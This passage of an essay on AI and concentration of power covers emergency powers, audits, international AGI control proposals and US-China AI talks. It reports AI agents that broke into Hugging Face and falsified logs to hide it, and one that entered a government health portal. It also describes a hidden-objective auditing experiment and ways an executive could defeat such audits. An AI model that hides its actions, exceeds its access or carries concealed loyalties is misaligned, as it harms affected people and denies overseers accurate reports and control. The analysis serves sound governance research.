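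Forethought suggests making the leading project sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model, so that no project gets too far ahead. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the buyers would be a year behind, which is longer than recent estimates of the American lead over China. The rule might therefore have to cover newer models.

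### Watching the people in charge

Legislatures and courts can stop an executive from using secrecy and emergency powers to entrench itself if they can demand documents, question staff and cut off money. They also need their own experts, or they will have to believe whatever the project's staff tell them. The executive can still withhold the documents, appeal every court order and wait for the next election.

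A leader who declares an emergency may also be able to veto the legislature's attempt to end it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but after a Supreme Court decision in 1983, the president could veto such a vote. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. A law on AI emergencies would be stronger if each emergency ended automatically unless the legislature voted to continue it.

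Outside auditors are the main defence against secret loyalties. In an experiment at Anthropic in 2025, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth failed because it could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. An executive who wanted to defeat an audit could therefore grant access to the model but withhold the data, or choose an auditor who did not press for it. The audits promised in the White House accord of September 2026 are vulnerable to this because each company hires its own auditor.

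He could also show the auditors one model and use another. To guard against this, the project could publish a digital fingerprint of the audited weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An independent inspector would then have to check that fingerprint against the model actually running, and a military project would probably refuse to let the inspector in.

Whistleblowers can break secrecy and report surveillance of opponents, provided they can reach someone the executive does not control. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Congress learned of it anyway, and the House impeached Trump, though the Senate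 acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson.

The law protected the complaint better than it protected the official who handled it. Letting staff go directly to a legislative committee whose members the executive cannot dismiss would be safer. AI weakens even this safeguard, because very few people could report a project that needs only a handful of staff.

### Rules and deadlines set in advance

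Published rules for an AI system's conduct could partly replace the people who used to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power. A developer would train its models to refuse such help to anyone, including the developer and the head of state, and would publish the rule so that outsiders could test whether the models follow it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to refuse even if Anthropic asks. Such a rule would block a developer from openly making its models loyal to one leader.

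But whoever controls the training can change the rules. A government could commission a military model without them, and Anthropic's constitution does not cover some of the company's specialised models. A leader could also divide a coup into small tasks that looked lawful, such as checking a list of judges' addresses. Judging legality is hard for a model when lawyers disagree, and a model that refused too readily could disobey a legitimate government. The rules would be most useful in extreme cases, such as an order to arrest the legislature. They would also be more useful if changing them required the consent of people outside the executive.

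Expiry dates are meant to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. They worked in March 2020, when Congress did not renew a part of the Patriot Act that the National Security Agency had used to collect phone records in bulk. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire in April 1937. By then the Nazi Party was the only legal party, and parliament renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

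An expiry date on a legal power protects people only if those who vote on renewal remain free to refuse. Expiry also leaves in place what officials built under that power. If a law on AI surveillance expired, the cameras, databases and trained models would still exist. The law should therefore require officials to delete or hand over these things on the same date, and someone outside the executive should check that they have.

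### Biology and nanotechnology

Control of dangerous biology gives a ruler less usable power. An engineered germ could infect his own soldiers and supporters, and he would still need people to arrest opponents and count votes. The Soviet Union's biological weapons did not help the Communist Party keep power in 1991. A government that secretly held both a germ and the only vaccine would be more dangerous, since it could threaten others and choose whom to protect. But it would need many people to make and deliver the vaccine, and the germ might mutate so that the vaccine no longer worked. Enforcing controls is also less threatening in biology, because records of DNA orders reveal little about people who never buy DNA.

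Human genetics could give a government more lasting power. Caplan imagined a regime that used genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party, or bred docile citizens. He put the risk of lasting world tyranny more than three times higher if governments regulated genetic screening extensively than if parents made their own choices. He argued that private use would preserve variety because parents want different things for their children. Using genetics to entrench power would be slow, since children take decades to become officials. Scientists can also still predict very little about a person's politics from DNA.

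Molecular nanotechnology might confer more power than synthetic biology or artificial general intelligence, if anyone could make it work. Phoenix and Treder, who had proposed the single nanofactory programme, wrote a chapter on its dangers for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. They expected nanofactories to make weapons, including remotely operated robots that could occupy territory without soldiers. A country that made everything it needed at home would depend less on trade. If machines also took over most jobs, the economy would no longer need many people, which would make them easier to oppress. *AI-Enabled Coups* described much the same mechanism seventeen years later.

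Phoenix and Treder thought that a lead of a few months might be decisive, because nanofactories could build more nanofactories. If every government expected whichever one acquired the technology first to attack immediately, a government that acquired it and had not been attacked would conclude that it was first. It would then have a strong reason to strike before its lead disappeared, and the war could produce a global dictator. They noted that another writer, Mark Gubrud, instead expected countries to develop the technology at a similar pace, so that none would have a clear advantage.

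Phoenix and Treder suggested an open research organisation that would develop defences and give them to everyone. This would do more to prevent a monopoly of force than their earlier plan for a single administrator, but it would work only if defence turned out to be fairly easy, and they could not predict whether it would. They also expected most of the work on advanced weapons to be writing the software that controls them. If they were right, a ruler with a nanofactory would still need many loyal programmers, unless he had AI that could do their work.

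## Rival states and international control

A government that takes over its own AI companies ends the race between them but may start one between states, which have armies and can borrow more than any company. The government has no authority over foreign laboratories, so it has to bargain with other governments or pressure them.

### Why two governments race

Suppose two states can each hold back a dangerous technology or race to develop it. In each cell of the table, the first number is what State A gets and the second is what State B gets, in arbitrary units.

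| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to race. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing companies with national projects does not change the order of these payoffs. It may even increase the gain from racing alone, since a state can turn a technical lead into military power more easily than a company can.

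Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of finding a secret programme early enough for the other state to catch up, after which both states race and each gets 1. A state that cheats can then expect 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once d is above one half. If sanctions took another 2 from a state caught cheating, d would only need to be above one third.

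Each state also has to expect the other to keep its word. If B cheats while A holds back, A gets an average of only d, less than the 1 it would have got by racing from the start. With d at 60 percent and no sanctions, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. With d at 80 percent, a 14 percent likelihood would be enough, so with good inspection A needs much less trust in B, though it still needs some.

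The choice also depends on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. Suppose the first state to succeed has a chance c of causing a disaster that leaves both states with −10. Racing against a state that holds back is then worth 5 − 15c, which is less than the 3 from also holding back if c is above about 13 percent. If both leaders thought c was that high, and each knew the other did, they could hold back without inspectors. A leader who regards the warnings as a hoax, as Trump has called them, would put c near zero and keep racing.

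### The plan for an international owner

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, the department's second most senior official, how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, led the five consultants who did most of the work. The others were Oppenheimer and three company executives. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March.

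The consultants counted three activities as dangerous: mining uranium and thorium, producing fissile material in quantity, and making weapons from it. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the mines, run the production plants and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could get licences for safe work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. The consultants also counted some power reactors as safe, because they hoped to "denature" the fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs. They were too optimistic about denaturing, especially for plutonium.

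The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 rejected the idea of letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection. It argued that inspectors would have to notice a small diversion of material inside an enormous factory and guess what its managers intended. They would also be policing people who resented them, and few good scientists would want such a job, so the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. The report proposed international ownership instead, which would make violations much easier to identify. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant that did not belong to the international authority would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with it. The authority could also attract good scientists, since it would be doing the most advanced research itself.

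This argument also applies to AI, because large data centres are easy to find but it is hard to tell from outside what they are computing. If nobody except an international body were allowed to own data centres of that size, an unauthorised one could be identified without knowing what it was computing.

The consultants also planned for a breakdown of international control. They wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the consultants expected the government to need perhaps a year or more to make bombs with what it had taken.

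### What Baruch changed and why the Soviet Union refused

The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen for the task, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but was willing to let it control the mines rather than own them. His main additions were guaranteed punishment for violators and an end to the veto in such cases. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

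Baruch had a point, because a penalty does not deter a state from cheating if that state can veto it. But Acheson thought removing the veto was useless against a great power. Only a war could punish the Soviet Union, and countries would decide whether to fight one without regard to the UN's voting rules. Baruch's demand also gave the Soviet government, which expected to lose most UN votes, a good reason to refuse.

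Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban.

Each side wanted the other to take the early risk. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while inspectors learned where the Soviet Union had its uranium and factories. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have their bombs and would know which Soviet sites to target. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was secretly arming.

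Soviet leaders also did not want a foreign body to own part of their industry or send its staff around a closed country. The American navy increased suspicion by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Above all, Stalin had ordered his own bomb the previous August. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December. Five days later, the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

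Stalin would probably have rejected the original version too, because it would have stopped him from getting a bomb, so Baruch's changes may have removed only a small chance of agreement. The dispute over timing would be hard to avoid in any negotiation where one side is ahead. The leader wants to keep its advantage until it can trust the controls, and the follower does not want an agreement that makes that advantage permanent.

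Governments eventually chose the kind of inspection that the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries own. In the 1980s Iraq did secret weapons work at a nuclear centre that the agency's inspectors visited regularly, the weakness the consultants had predicted. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, so imperfect inspection combined with scarce material has worked better than the consultants expected.

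### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. In the 1990s diplomats drafted an addition that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has an agency with several hundred staff, and by 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile member states had declared.

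Biology is much harder to inspect. The tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a government can destroy its stock and regrow it from a small vial. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention anyway, partly because it thought germ weapons added little to its nuclear ones. In the payoff table, racing alone was worth less than 3 to the Americans, so they had no reason to cheat even without inspectors. Soviet leaders disagreed and secretly expanded their programme. Many governments expect AGI to be extremely valuable, so an unverified ban on it would probably fare worse.

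### Four proposals for AGI

Two recent proposals would put AGI under shared ownership. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), would give one international organisation the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies build AGI together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments as well as companies to stop development, and in November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on each state's fear of sabotage by its rivals to restrain AI development. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

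| Proposal | Who would own advanced AI | Who could join | How others would catch cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium | Any state that accepts the ban on outside work | Largely left open |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, its allies and their companies | Allies first, with agreements with adversaries last | Chip registers, audits and data centre inspections |
| MIRI's treaty | Nobody, as long as the halt lasts | All states, led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, spying and whistleblowers |
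| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state or its companies | Nobody has to join anything | Spying |

MAGIC resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and the treaty body that Rothblatt proposed for nanotechnology. Its member states would ban all work on advanced AI outside it, allow narrow systems built for particular tasks, and share the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not answer the obvious objection that a powerful country could refuse to join and continue that work. They state that they are not addressing whether a ban is politically feasible or how to enforce it, and present MAGIC as a goal governments could aim for.

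Rival states have shared ownership of difficult technology before, with mixed results. The United States, China, Russia, the European Union and three other members signed an agreement in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They planned to start it in about ten years but now expect to begin research in 2034. A similar delay would ruin a plan for joint AGI development if anyone else were building AGI, but would otherwise be harmless. Jointly owned technology can also leak. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch supplier to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company, and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme.

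### An alliance that controls the chips

Belfield addresses enforcement more directly than the MAGIC proposal. Governments would require companies first to give notice of their largest training runs, then to assess the risks, and eventually to get permission. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would check each country's rules and help members share the benefits. Under a separate agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, and then absorb the remaining projects.

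Auditors could send coded questions to random chips in a data centre to detect secret training. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported job, and the auditors would not learn what the job involved. Belfield thinks the supply chain makes such controls easier than nuclear ones. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but only one to three companies carry out many steps in making AI chips.

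The partnership's weakness is that China would at first be outside it, and could respond to an American-led project by speeding up its own. Belfield answers that the alliance would eventually reach agreements with its adversaries, who would have an incentive to accept because they would want the chips. This incentive may be fading. American officials allow Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported in November 2026 that few were ordering it because China was trying to develop its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, which would still give the alliance some time to bargain. Belfield also acknowledges that the scheme would be much less attractive if better methods made large amounts of compute unnecessary.

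### A halt that binds governments too

MIRI's staff expect any government that builds superintelligence soon to lose control of it, so they do not think moving the work from companies to states would make it safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspections and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could agree to build it before they agreed that a halt was necessary. The halt might last decades, until scientists understood the systems well enough to continue.

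The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit, so a small hidden group of chips could not do much with present methods. Because better methods would change this, the treaty would also restrict research into them.

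Acheson's objection to Baruch is also the strongest objection to this treaty. Neither the United States nor China could force the other to obey without risking war, since both have nuclear weapons. The draft does not avoid this problem, because it would let members act against a state close to building superintelligence, first through measures such as seizing chips and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. MIRI would reply that a war over superintelligence is less bad than superintelligence itself, and that members who agreed on the limits in advance would be less likely to misread each other. Both arguments will persuade only governments that already think the danger is extreme.

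Washington and Beijing show little sign of that belief. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Shortly afterwards, Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong opposed new calls by Amodei and Altman to slow down AI. One of them was Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he put development above everything else but would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Those restrictions would cover some of the systems that MIRI fears most.

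### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states would try to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate them. States would spy on the project, then attack its computers, and if that failed they might bomb its data centres. If every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. The three writers call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty, and they think states already have reason to behave this way.

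But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect, because a country that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until an enemy attacks, while one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. If it cannot see how close the rival is, it may attack too early or too late. Barnett and Scher add that MAIM depends on laboratories being secure enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. They expect this to become harder if training no longer requires many thousands of chips, and rate the risk of war as high.

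As a partial reply, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell each other which projects they would attack and in what order they would use different kinds of sabotage, starting with the least violent. It also recommends that they build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection, so that rivals do not have to guess. These steps would make sabotage less dangerous, but they require much of the same communication and openness as a treaty.

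Accidents could cause a war under this arrangement. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If similar agents had entered a Chinese military network during a crisis, the Chinese government might have mistaken an American company's accident for the start of an American attack.

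### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to address this danger. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

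Bessent, who leads the American side, wants to use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The talks are not negotiations over a halt or a joint project. Former National Security Council official Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, VOA reported. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to concede much.

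The incident channel does not seem ready for use. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The American government has so far demanded such reports without a clear penalty for companies that fail to report. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Likely cases include an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country and an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

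Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, and the Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put that in writing. The new understanding is broader but less binding. The two governments have not explained how they would check compliance, which would be hard because an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or just pressed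 a button.

China and the United States set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary published three days before the scheduled round, Gilad Abiri argued that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is sensible, because a hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong, and both governments already have some experience checking models before release.

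Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior attention but also exposes it to trade disputes. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The US Commerce Department has made it harder for Chinese organisations to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Beijing may see this much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, with the leading country asking for openness while trying to preserve its lead.

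### Whether an international owner would be safer

International ownership could make it much harder for a single leader to abuse AGI. Suppose five governments owned an AGI project and all of them had to approve each new use. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of approving an abusive use, the chance that all five would approve it would be about 0.03 percent. If three votes were enough, the chance would be about 6 percent, as with the five-part key described earlier.

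The veto that Baruch wanted to abolish would have let a state that broke the rules block its own punishment. In a joint AI project, a veto over how the system is used would be valuable because it would protect the other members. A well-designed project might let any two members stop a training run and require all of them to agree before it restarts.

Still, the 20 percent chances would not be independent. Governments disagree about using AI against each other, but many would like a better way to watch their own citizens. Five such governments might approve a surveillance system without dispute, and objectors could not turn to a freer country with equal technology.

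The location of the machines also matters. Lilienthal's group could spread plants among countries because a government that seized one would get only the material inside it. A government that seized a data centre would get a copy of the whole model, even if other members also had copies. Keeping the machines in one country would leave fewer copies to steal, but the other members would depend on that country's goodwill. Splitting the key to the weights would not help once the model was running.

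Citizens would also have less power over an international owner than over their own government. They could not vote out its managers, and they might not be able to sue it, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and nearly 10,000 people died. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of the UN's immunity, and the UN did not acknowledge its part in the outbreak until 2016. An international AGI project should therefore give up its immunity for accidents and answer to a court that its managers did not appoint.

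Caplan's fear of a world without independent rivals applies more to MAGIC than to MIRI's treaty. MAGIC would have both the only advanced AI and the right to stop anyone else from building it. Under the treaty's halt, inspectors would have great powers to search data centres, but neither they nor their governments would have a superintelligence to misuse. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that arms control treaties have not led to totalitarianism, and that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. Barnett and Scher favour a halt but rate its risk of locking in a bad regime as medium, the same as for leaving AI mostly to private companies. They rate the risk from an American national project as high.
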